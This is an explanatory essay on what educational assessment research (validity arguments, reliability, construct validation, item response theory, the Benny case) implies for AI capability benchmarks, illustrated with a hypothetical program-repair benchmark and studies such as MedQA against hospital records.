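# What Educational Research on Authentic and Formative Assessment Implies for AI Capability Evaluations

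## What do schools and AI laboratories each mean by a test?

Educational assessment is the practice of gathering evidence about what people know and can do, in order to teach them, grade them or judge their schools. Its most formal tool is the test. The National Council on Measurement in Education, an American professional body, defines a test in its *Assessment Glossary* as a procedure that takes a systematic sample of someone's behaviour in a specified area and scores it by a standardised process. Because a test only samples behaviour, any conclusion about a person's wider ability is an inference. An examiner, for example, judges a pupil's algebra in general from twenty questions answered on one morning.

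An AI capability evaluation supports the same kind of inference about a machine. It tests what an AI model can do, such as write software or solve chemistry problems, rather than its values or manner. Most capability evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Schools have based decisions on test scores since the mid-nineteenth century, and education researchers have spent decades finding out when those scores reflect ability and when they reflect only preparation for the test. Much of what they learned may apply to AI models, though some of it probably does not.

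### One evaluation, step by step

The running example here is the claim that a model is competent at finding and fixing faults in small programs. Competence means an ability that holds across the whole range of tasks a claim covers. This claim covers any small faulty program, including programs that nobody has written yet. In this hypothetical example, the company behind the model bases the claim on a benchmark of 200 faulty programs.

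Building the benchmark begins with collecting items. An item is one question or task in a test. Here, each item consists of a short program with a fault and a description of what the program should do. One item might be a function that should return the largest number in a list. The function starts with zero as its "largest so far" and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number in the list. It correctly returns 7 for the list 3, 7, 2, but for −4, −1, −9 it returns 0, which is not in the list.

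The evaluators then write a prompt, the text that the model receives, which contains the program, the description, and an instruction to find the fault and return a corrected version. They also decide whether the model may run the program before answering, how much computing it may use, and how many attempts it gets. These choices are part of elicitation, which also includes any extra training that evaluators give a model so that it shows what it can do. A model usually does better when it can test its repairs, so a score reflects both the model and the elicitation.

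Next, the model produces an output. According to *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological measurement to AI, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far, and builds its answer one fragment at a time. If the software draws each fragment at random according to those probabilities, the same model can repair a program on one run and fail on the next. In the example, a good output would start from the first number in the list instead of zero.

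A scoring rule turns the output into a number. The evaluators' software runs the repaired function on several lists whose largest members are already known, and awards 1 if every result is right and 0 otherwise. Other benchmarks compare the output with an answer key, or have a person or another language model grade it using a rubric, a set of written criteria.

Finally, the evaluators average the results. If the model repaired 164 of the 200 programs, it scores 82 per cent. The company publishes that score, which covers only those 200 programs, alongside its claim about all the others.

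### The same parts in a school examination

Each of these parts has a counterpart in a public examination.

| Part | School examination | AI capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test-taker | The pupil | The model |
| Teacher | School staff | The developer, the company that trains the model |
| Teaching | Lessons, homework, practice papers | Training on a vast body of text, then on examples and feedback |
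| Item | A question on the paper | A faulty program |
| Conditions | Instructions, time limit, permitted calculator | Prompt, tools, computing budget |
| Answer | The pupil's script | The model's output |
| Marking | A mark scheme | A scoring rule |
| Result | A mark or grade | An average score |
| Examiner | An examination board | The benchmark's authors and whoever runs it |
| Reader | Parents, universities, employers, ministries | Customers, investors, researchers, regulators |

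Schools and AI laboratories differ most in the examiner row. A public examination normally keeps the teacher and the examiner separate, whereas an AI developer often acts as both, running a benchmark on its own model, choosing the elicitation method and announcing the result. The readers of these results increasingly include governments. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that public oversight of AI now relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

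The words "developer" and "benchmark" mean different things in education and AI. In education, a "test developer" writes the test, whereas an AI developer trains the model that takes it. A school "benchmark assessment", according to NCME, is a test that pupils take at set points during a course so that teachers can check their progress towards longer-term goals. An AI benchmark need not measure progress through a course.

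### Construct, domain, validity and reliability

British learner drivers take two tests, which together illustrate most of the vocabulary of measurement. In the theory test, candidates have 57 minutes to answer 50 questions (government guidance page *Multiple-choice questions*). They need 43 correct answers and must also pass a separate hazard perception part (*Pass mark and test result*). The road test involves around 40 minutes of driving, including reversing and some independent driving (*What happens during the test*). Candidates can pass with up to 15 minor faults, but no serious or dangerous ones (*Driving test faults and your result*).

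A construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly. For the driving theory test, it is knowledge of the rules of the road and safe practice, and for the road test, it is the ability to drive safely without supervision. Someone can know the rules and safe practice well without being able to drive safely alone.

The domain is the set of all tasks to which a claim about competence applies. A driving licence covers decades of driving on motorways and country lanes, in ice, fog and the dark, but the examiner samples only 40 minutes of driving. In the running example, the company needs to specify how long a small program is, which programming languages are included, and what kinds of fault the programs contain. Until it does, nobody can tell whether its 200 items are a fair sample.

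Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a test score, so it belongs to the interpretation or use and not to the test itself. For example, passing a driving theory test is good evidence that a learner knows the rules but poor evidence that they can drive. The *Validity* chapter of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and other bodies, treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as an error.

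Whether a road test is valid also depends on how its result is interpreted. Smith, Christmas and colleagues (2025) report in *Equality in the driving test* that men in Great Britain pass the road test more often than women but have a higher risk of injury collisions when they begin driving. In *Driving Tests*, Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 people who had passed with their questionnaire answers about accidents in their first six months on the road. The number of minor faults in the test had no relation to the number of accidents for men, and only a weak one for women. But people with many faults also drove fewer miles and drove less in the dark. After adjusting for age, mileage and night driving, Baughan and Sexton found that more faults were associated with more accidents. The fault count therefore gives some support to the claim that one new driver is less safe per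 mile than another, but very little to the prediction that this driver will have more accidents in the coming months.

*Validity* also holds that the makers of a test must provide such evidence for the uses they intend, and that anyone who puts the scores to a new use must provide it for that use. If a hospital took the 82 per cent as proof that the model could maintain its patient records system, the hospital would have to supply the evidence.

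Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same with other tasks, with other graders or on another occasion. Baughan and Sexton persuaded 366 learners to take the road test twice within a few days, and told them the first result only after the second test. 64 per cent got the same result both times, 20 per cent failed and then passed, and 16 per cent passed and then failed. With those pass rates, about 52 per cent would have got the same result twice even if the two results had been unrelated.

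Baughan and Sexton suggest that the inconsistent verdicts come from candidates who are only just good enough. Examiners are probably not the cause, since pairs of British examiners in the same car agree closely. Suppose a learner makes an average of one serious fault per test, and such faults occur at random (as a Poisson process). The chance of a test with no serious fault is then e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and the chance that two tests give the same verdict is 0.37² + 0.63², or about 0.53. For a learner who averages one serious fault in ten tests, the chance of matching verdicts is 0.83. Elsewhere, examiners were also a source of inconsistency. For one drive test, California's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2020) reports a reliability of only .28 between examiners and .51 between routes, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency.

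A model that samples its answers at random resembles the borderline learner, because on programs it can only sometimes repair, a second run may reverse the result of the first. These reversals largely cancel out over a long test, so a benchmark with thousands of items can give almost the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. Ye and colleagues observe that AI benchmarks tend to be reliable because they have so many items, while validity is not their builders' main concern. The builders typically take questions from existing collections, experts or paid crowds and report the average score, so the construct is whatever the questions happen to have in common. Makers of psychological tests are supposed to define the construct first and then write items to fit it.

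### Chosen answers, produced work, and what happens to the result

In a driving theory test, the candidate picks each answer from a list, while in the road test the candidate has to drive. The road test is a performance task, which means the test-taker produces work or carries out a procedure instead of choosing an answer. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark and markers have no reason to disagree about them, but blind guessing among four options will still get about a quarter right. A performance task usually needs a judge to score the work.

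In the running example, evaluators could show the model four lines of a program and ask which one contains the fault, or they could require a working repair. The first version tests whether the model can find the fault, but not whether it can fix it. The second is a performance task, but that does not make it authentic assessment, which uses tasks that resemble the work for which the ability matters. Professional programmers are seldom given a twenty-line function and told that it contains exactly one fault.

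The terms formative and summative describe how people use a result. Assessment is formative when its results change what someone teaches or trains next, and summative when people use the results to report, rank or certify. The educational researcher Robert Stake compared formative assessment to a cook tasting the soup, and summative assessment to the guests tasting the same soup.

The same driving test can also be used either to guide a learner's practice or to decide who gets a licence. *Carry out mock driving tests for your pupils*, published by DVSA, the British agency that runs the tests, encourages instructors to rehearse the full test with learners, using about 40 minutes of testing, the examiner's wording and the official categories of fault. The instructor keeps all comments until the end, and the learner then knows what to practise. In the official test, the same procedure decides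 who gets a licence. The official result can be formative too, because the letter sent after a failed theory test lists the parts on which the candidate fell short. Baughan and Sexton argue that the road test's main function is to make learners practise more before they drive alone, since most people who fail train more and try again.

AI developers use benchmarks both formatively and summatively. The company uses its benchmark formatively if it runs the 200 programs halfway through training, notices that its model makes mistakes with negative numbers, and adds training examples that involve them. When it later publishes the 82 per cent, it is using the benchmark summatively, but it has already used the same items to guide training.

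### How the two traditions met

American schools began using written tests in the 1840s as part of a dispute between Horace Mann, secretary of the Massachusetts Board of Education, and Boston's headmasters. Two of Mann's allies set the city's pupils written questions that their teachers had not seen. *Lessons From the Past*, the historical chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Testing in American Schools* (1992), a report for the US Congress, records 17,216 correct answers out of a possible 57,873. Complaints followed at once. Mann's ally Samuel Gridley Howe noted that pupils could give the date of the embargo, a ban on trade, but could not explain what it did. Officials soon used written examinations to compare schools, although nobody had designed them for that purpose, and by the 1870s some school leaders considered this use unjust.

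Testing still spread. Psychologists developed tests of mental ability around 1900, and the US Army tested large numbers of recruits during the First World War. Multiple-choice questions and scoring machines then made it cheap to test whole populations. By 1992, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, no other country tested its schoolchildren as often or as seriously as the United States.

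In the late 1980s and early 1990s, reformers turned against multiple-choice tests and called for performance tasks such as essays, experiments and extended problems. Linn, in *Educational Assessment*, examined plans for a national examination system that would rely heavily on such tasks and be used to drive reform. The measurement problem Linn saw was that a pupil's performance depends heavily on the particular task. Other researchers concentrated on formative assessment in the classroom. That work continues, and Tucker, Armour-Thomas and Gordon (2025), in *Handbook for Assessment in the Service of Learning*, collect much of it and argue that education has long used assessment too narrowly.

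AI researchers took an interest in human tests early on. Ye and colleagues trace this interest to a 1964 program by Evans that solved parts of intelligence tests, and to a proposal in the early 2000s for "psychometric AI", systems that would excel at every established test of mental ability. In practice, however, the field relied on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed for the article, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers now publish new benchmarks for language models, and models solve them, in quick succession.

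Partly for that reason, some AI researchers have begun to use methods from educational measurement. Ye and colleagues describe a procedure by Liu and colleagues that requires a benchmark's builders to justify each design decision, from the choice of capability to the evidence for it. They also describe an eight-step method by Fang and colleagues that gave different results from conventional benchmarking in a trial on eighth-grade mathematics. Several groups use item response theory, a statistical model from school testing that jointly estimates the test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. Researchers do not yet agree on what there is to measure. Federiakin, like Ilić and Gignac, analysed the pattern of models' scores across benchmarks and found a single general ability behind them. Burnell and colleagues, working with 27 cognitive tasks, found three abilities: reasoning, comprehension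 and core language modelling. The results may differ because the studies used different models and benchmarks.

Comparing the two traditions raises two questions. The first is how a test could show competence at all, or what evidence would justify drawing conclusions about programs outside the benchmark from 164 repaired programs. The second is which failures of school testing are likely to recur with AI models. In one such failure, the driver licensing agency published every question in its theory test until January 2012, so candidates could learn the correct options by heart. The government press release *Better testing for better drivers* (2012) announced the end of the practice, in the hope that learners would study the topics instead. The counterpart in AI is contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in a model's training data. The agency could solve its problem by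 writing new questions and keeping them secret, but many AI benchmarks are published on the internet, where developers also get text to train their models.

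## When does a score support a claim about competence?

Psychologists in the early twentieth century usually judged a test by how well its scores matched something they could observe, which they called a criterion. An employer might give applicants a wooden-block puzzle because people who do well at it turn out to be good workers, even if the job doesn't involve blocks. School examiners could instead define the syllabus and check that the questions sampled it fairly. Neither method works well for a trait such as anxiety or an ability such as reasoning, because no single observation settles who has it and nobody can list every task that calls for it.

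Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) That result is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. A psychologist who concludes that the test measures proneness to anxiety is adding an interpretation, which needs more evidence because the test might instead measure academic ambition, which could also make students sweat. Suppose the scores also correlate .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. That pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call this process construct validation. The investigator derives predictions from the interpretation,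 including predictions that some things will be unrelated to the scores, and checks them.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, extended the idea to all testing, most fully in a 1989 handbook chapter. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argues that a score depends on the questions, the test-taker and the circumstances, so validity is a property of the interpretation, not the test. Comparing scores with a criterion or checking the test against a syllabus can still provide evidence for or against an interpretation. Kane turned this into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The person making a claim writes it out as an argument that includes every inference and assumption between the test-taker's answers and the conclusion, then asks whether each is plausible.

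Some theorists still treat validity as a property of the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) contrasts Kane's account with that of Borsboom and colleagues, who consider a test valid when the attribute it is meant to measure causes its results. Kane's account has a practical advantage for AI because evaluators can examine a claim about repairing programs without first settling whether a language model has a corresponding inner ability.

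### Two ways for a score to mislead

One of the two threats to validity that Messick names is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a high score cannot support a claim about calculation in general. In the running example, the 200 programs might all have a fault confined to one line. The score would then provide no evidence about faults that arise when two functions each look correct but use different conventions, such as numbering list positions from 0 in one and from 1 in the other.

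The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ because of something outside the construct. It can make a test too hard for some test-takers, as when a science test requires advanced reading. A model might repair a program correctly and still get 0 because it added a sentence of explanation and the scoring software accepts only code. Construct-irrelevant variance can also make a test too easy. Messick's examples include a reading passage that some pupils already know and a sight-reading test that uses a piece the musician has practised. Contamination is the equivalent for a model.

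Whether a skill or a formatting requirement is irrelevant to a score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Messick notes that reading skill distorts a score if the claim concerns scientific knowledge, but not if the aim is to predict success in a job that requires both reading and scientific knowledge. A customer whose software accepts only bare code can reasonably count the model's extra sentence as a failure. If a company publishes 82 per cent without stating its claim, readers cannot tell which kind of failure the other 18 per cent represents.

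### From 164 repairs to a decision

Kane's argument usually has four links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. In the running example, these links lead from the model's outputs to a decision about how to use the model.

Scoring is the step from an output to a mark. The company assumes that a 1 means a repaired program. To support this, it could ask programmers to judge a sample of the repairs and compare their judgments with the software's scores. Scoring can fail for the function that goes wrong only on lists of negative numbers. If every list the evaluators use includes a positive number, the faulty function passes every check, and a model that returns it unchanged earns full marks.

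Generalisation is the inference from the model's score on the 200 programs to its success rate on all the programs that could equally well have been in the benchmark. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), from Cambridge Assessment, describes this larger set as the tasks that an assessment might reasonably have encompassed, given its syllabus. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions: the items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. When all three hold, the standard error of the score is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or about 0.027, so the model's true success rate probably lies between 77 and 87 per cent. But the company broke the first condition by using the same 200 programs to guide training. The calculation also fails if the 200 items are really twenty programs with ten small variations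 each.

Extrapolation is the step from performance on benchmark-like programs to performance on the faults that programmers meet at work. The most direct evidence would come from giving the model a sample of real faults, with the files and vague complaints that accompanied them, and comparing the results with those from the benchmark. Programmers at work also examine programs that turn out to have no fault. A model that always changes something could do very well on 200 faulty programs but damage sound ones, and a benchmark without sound programs could not reveal this problem.

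The decision link runs from the model's competence to an action, and it needs evidence about the consequences of errors. If the model fails on 18 per cent of real faults, it will leave about 180 of every 1,000 unrepaired or badly repaired. A programmer who reads each suggestion may lose a few minutes on each of these. A firm that lets the model alter its payroll system unsupervised may underpay people for months. The score and the competence are the same in both cases, but the decision to use the model may be right in one and wrong in the other. Messick includes such consequences in validity itself, which is controversial, but Kane's argument also has to address them whenever the claim is that someone should act on a score.

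Adding items to the benchmark narrows the statistical margin in the generalisation link. It does nothing for the other three.

### Building the evidence into the test

Test designers can plan for these links before writing any questions. In evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy and others developed for educational tests, they state the claim, decide what behaviour would count as evidence for it, and then write tasks that would bring out that behaviour. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) describes the aim as eliminating alternative explanations for the result.

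For the running example, the claim might be that the model can find and fix a fault of any common kind in a program of up to fifty lines. Good evidence would be that the model removes the cause of the fault, keeps everything else working, and leaves sound programs alone. But the model might succeed because it remembers the program, or because it changes whatever looks unusual. Evaluators could therefore write new programs, each in a faulty and a sound version, with some harmless oddities in both. The scoring software would run inputs that trigger the fault and inputs that do not. Twenty such pairs for each kind of fault might support the claim better than thousands of programs from a public collection.

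According to Federiakin, benchmark builders have tended to treat a benchmark as a sample of everything an ability covers and to make it very large, which is feasible because models do not tire. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. But an ability such as mathematical reasoning is used in endlessly many situations, and even a huge benchmark can systematically omit some of them. Liu and colleagues adapt evidence-centred design to AI with a procedure for justifying each design decision. The drawback, as in education, is that this takes far more labour than copying and varying existing items.

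Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark builders provide the evidence that a validity argument needs. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. They used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189, then a language model to narrow them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The paper's eight recommendations appear below beside the reviewers' findings.

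| Recommendation | Practice in the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions lacked wide agreement |
| Measure only that ability | 21.1% required a structured answer format for at least some items |
| Choose representative items | 17.1% used random sampling at least in part; 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks |
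| Prepare for contamination | No overall figure |
| Compare models statistically | 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | No overall figure |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% presented some evidence |

The extrapolation link is especially weak. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting. The 53.4 per cent figure for validity evidence is also a lenient count, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

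These counts are approximate. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also missed benchmarks that AI companies released without a conference paper. Still, the counts would have to be far off for statistical testing to be common practice.

Bean and colleagues also apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but consider its connection to "logical reasoning" unclear. These two judgments are about different interpretations of the same questions and scores.

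### A medical benchmark against hospital records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested whether performance on MedQA extrapolates to real patients' notes. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing examination, and researchers often take a high score as a sign that a model has medical knowledge. For each question, Alaa and colleagues searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten patients whose doctors had written the correct answer, always a drug or a diagnosis, in their assessment and plan. They then tested whether models could reach the same decision from the doctors' notes.

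| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases matched to questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on MedQA, and the ranking changed. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the hospital cases. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, so MedQA scores did not predict how this group ranked on the hospital cases. If answering an exam question correctly had no connection with handling similar patients, the last column of the table would equal the one before it. It is higher for every model, and by at least 8 percentage points for five of them, so MedQA does measure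 something relevant. Even so, most models failed on more than half of the patients who matched exam questions they had answered correctly.

The reason for the drop is harder to identify. MedQA is multiple choice, unlike a hospital record, and all the models did worse when Alaa and colleagues added more options to the exam questions. The records also contained far more medical detail, much of it irrelevant, and MedQA asks about diagnosis more than treatment. But some of the drop may come from the hospital test itself. GPT-4 often gave no answer to real notes, which may have had more to do with the prompt or the model's caution than with its knowledge, though the correlation is still only about 0.18 without GPT-4. The matching was also crude, since a drug in a patient's plan need not be the only reasonable choice. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and the models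 are now old, so the size of the gap is little guide to how current models would do, though the method would work just as well on them.

### Looking for the ability behind the scores

When evaluators have no hospital record or other criterion to check scores against, they have to rely on patterns of correlation, as Cronbach and Meehl did with anxiety. A strong correlation between tests that should measure the same construct is convergent evidence, and a weak correlation between tests that should measure different constructs is discriminant evidence. For example, scores on a program-repair test should correlate strongly with scores on another program-repair test in a different format, and less strongly with scores on a history quiz.

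A latent-factor model makes this precise. In its simplest form, it treats the score of model *i* on benchmark *j* as

x*ᵢⱼ* = λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*

Here θ is the AI model's unobserved ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark score depends on that ability, and ε (the error) is everything else that affects the score, including chance. If scores and ability are standardized and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If the observed correlation is 0.95, the benchmarks must share something besides this ability, such as an answer format or a leaked source. Researchers then add factors until the statistical model reproduces the observed correlations well enough.

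Larger AI models tend to do better at almost everything, so their scores on different tests correlate. If children aged five to fifteen all took the same tests, their vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would also correlate, because all three improve with age, and someone running a factor analysis could easily mistake age for a general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AI researchers have made this kind of mistake, and that the general factor in studies such as Ilić and Gignac's is largely a proxy for model size.

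Kearns therefore built a "structured capabilities" model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce its scores. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI models, this approach fitted the data better for its complexity than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than a method that extrapolates from past scores without allowing for measurement error. A high correlation between two benchmarks is thus poor evidence that they measure the same thing, unless the analysis has accounted for size. These results do not prove that general ability in AI models is an illusion, since a larger model may be more able across the board.

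Item response theory applies the same reasoning to single questions. In a common version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above that level succeeds 88 per cent of the time and a model one unit below it 12 per cent. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent, and the item reveals much less. A negative *a* means that abler models do worse, which often points to a wrong answer key.

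*BenchMIRT*, published by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, used a version with several abilities. It analysed the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety, without using those category labels. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks matched the dimension that their names suggested, but several did not. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, depended much more on reasoning than on safety, so a low score may partly reflect a model's failure to track who was who in the question, an example of Messick's irrelevant difficulty. On WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and counts ignorance or refusal as the right response, models that reasoned better got lower scores. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, but its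 questions about reproducing copyrighted text had little to do with the safety dimension.

Ai2 found the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis, so the result is stable for these data. But a collection of reasoning and safety benchmarks was always likely to yield a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, and the dimensions' names are Ai2's interpretation. Other collections produce other results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks to look for separate factors within safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, rejects the idea that a single dimension explains the benchmark's scores, but the statistics could not identify what the additional dimensions were.

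The statistical tools used to analyse test scores may also be poorly suited to AI benchmarks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers developed these tools for human tests, which typically have many test-takers and comparatively few questions. AI benchmarks have few models and far more questions, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a smooth spread. Many models are also closely related, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 unrelated pupils would.

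### Must a benchmark measure an ability at all?

Some researchers would regard all this as unnecessary. They think a benchmark only has to predict performance or rank models correctly, and that talk of hidden abilities adds nothing. This view is older than AI, and Cronbach and Meehl quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion.

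For some purposes, a score can support a claim without a theory of abilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the standard case in machine learning, where researchers want to know how often a model will err on new data from the same source as the test. If the three conditions for generalisation hold, the average error on the test is a sound estimate of that rate. Rankings are often more stable than the estimates themselves, and they largely held when researchers built new versions of well-known test sets. If the company claims only that its model repairs more programs of this kind than a competitor's, it needs accurate scoring, a fair sample and a large enough difference between the scores.

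The MedQA results show the limits of this position. A ranking also holds only within a particular domain, and the exam's ranking did not carry over to hospital patients. Ranking first does not justify using a model, since the best model in the hospital test was wrong more often than right. A defender of prediction can answer that the hospital should test models on its own records. That answer is stronger for AI than it was for schools, because a model, unlike a pupil, can attempt thousands of new tasks in an afternoon. A software firm that has kept records of its last 500 faults may learn more from testing a model on them than from any theory of program repair.

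However, the firm's future programs may not resemble its past ones, and a regulator may have to judge a model before anyone has used it. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about counsellors, who must often predict how a client will behave in situations that no study has covered. To do so, counsellors have to rely on a general idea such as anxiety, which connects the new situation to the old evidence. Kearns's result suggests that the same holds for models, since separating abilities from size and error improved prediction on benchmarks outside the original set. The result comes from only one leaderboard, but it shows an improvement in prediction, which is the standard the sceptics themselves use.

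Public claims about AI also tend to go well beyond ranking. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compare benchmarks of general ability to a children's-book museum that is said to contain everything in the world. They accept that such benchmarks are useful but object to the claims of generality made for them. A company can avoid the problem of constructs by reporting only that its model repaired 164 of 200 listed programs and that a rival repaired 150. If it calls the model competent at repairing small programs, it is making a claim about programs outside the list, and it needs evidence for the steps that connect the score to that claim.

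## Does a right answer show understanding?

Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, describes how a twelve-year-old American pupil, Benny, explained his answers when asked how he got them. His teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics. His school used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone through printed exercises and moved on once they scored at least 80 per cent on a test. An aide marked the tests from an answer key.

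To add or multiply decimals, Benny ignored the decimal points, worked with the digits as whole numbers, and gave the result as many decimal places as the original numbers had in total. This procedure is correct for multiplication, where it gave him 8 × .4 = 3.2 and .7 × .5 = .35, and he would have earned full marks on a page of such questions. But he also used it for addition, where it gave .3 + .4 = .07. Nobody could tell from his multiplication marks alone whether he knew why the procedure worked or just counted decimal places whatever the operation.

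Benny turned fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers, so 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5, and he saw no problem with this. When he scored below 80 per cent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match. The answer key made this worse because it accepted only one form of each answer. Benny knew that 2/4 equals 1/2 and that the aide would still mark one of them wrong, so he came to believe that his other rejected answers were right too. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks, spending much of that time on remedial work. Five weeks later, Benny correctly gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, but still gave .07 for .3 + .4.

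Benny's case shows that a pupil can be near the top of the class and still misunderstand material he has already passed. A study of one pupil cannot show how common such misunderstandings are. Erlwanger also does not report which marks Benny earned with false rules and which he earned by matching the answer key.

### Finding the method behind the answer

Asking pupils to produce a short answer instead of choosing one is not enough on its own to show that they understand. Benny's programme already did this much of the time, by asking him to fill in blanks.

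Question writers can also choose numbers for which each wrong rule gives a different wrong answer. In an early paper on diagnosing wrong rules in arithmetic, Brown and Burton (1978) called them procedural bugs. The sum .3 + .4 exposes Benny's rule, but a pupil who lines up the last digits instead of the decimal points will still get .7. The sum .8 + .15 separates all three methods, because the correct one gives .95, lining up the last digits gives .23, and Benny's rule gives .023. However, someone has to know the wrong rules beforehand to choose such numbers.

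An interviewer does not need to know them. The pupil can think aloud while working, or explain an answer afterwards and then try a variation. While finding out what Benny believed, Erlwanger took care not to teach him or hint at which answers were correct. Goldin (1997), in *Observing Mathematical Problem Solving through Task-Based Interviews*, notes that researchers came to accept structured interviews as mathematics teaching put more weight on concepts, because interviews do not rely only on counts of correct answers. Interviews take far more time than a written test, so schools rarely use them for whole classes.

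Schools often lose very little by using multiple choice to rank students. In 2003, Michael Rodriguez combined 56 correlations from 29 studies between scores on multiple-choice questions and scores on questions where students produced their own answers, correcting for measurement error. The average correlation was close to 1 when both versions used the same question. It was lower when the questions differed, particularly when the produced answers were essays. Bennett, Rock and Wang found something similar in 1991 for the American Advanced Placement examination in computer science, which combined multiple-choice questions with longer questions that students answered in their own words and code. A single underlying ability was the simplest explanation for the results of both parts. They suggested that a one-year course might give students little chance to become good at one kind of question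 but not the other.

Students can do better on one format than the other even when the correlation between their scores is near 1. Such a correlation also would not reveal Benny's rule if both formats tested only multiplication.

### Answering from the options alone

Multiple choice is riskier with models. When a writer invents wrong options by altering the right answer, the right answer often has the most in common with the others. If the options are 3.2, 32, .32 and 3.4, a test-taker could pick 3.2 for this reason without seeing the question.

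Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how well a model can answer from such clues alone. They trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not been trained on.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
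| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and a language model wrote the extra wrong ones. The extra options made guessing less likely to succeed but left more clues to the right answer. The figures show how much the options reveal, but not how much models normally use those clues. The same small model scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro without the special training, and a model that can see the question may ignore the clues.

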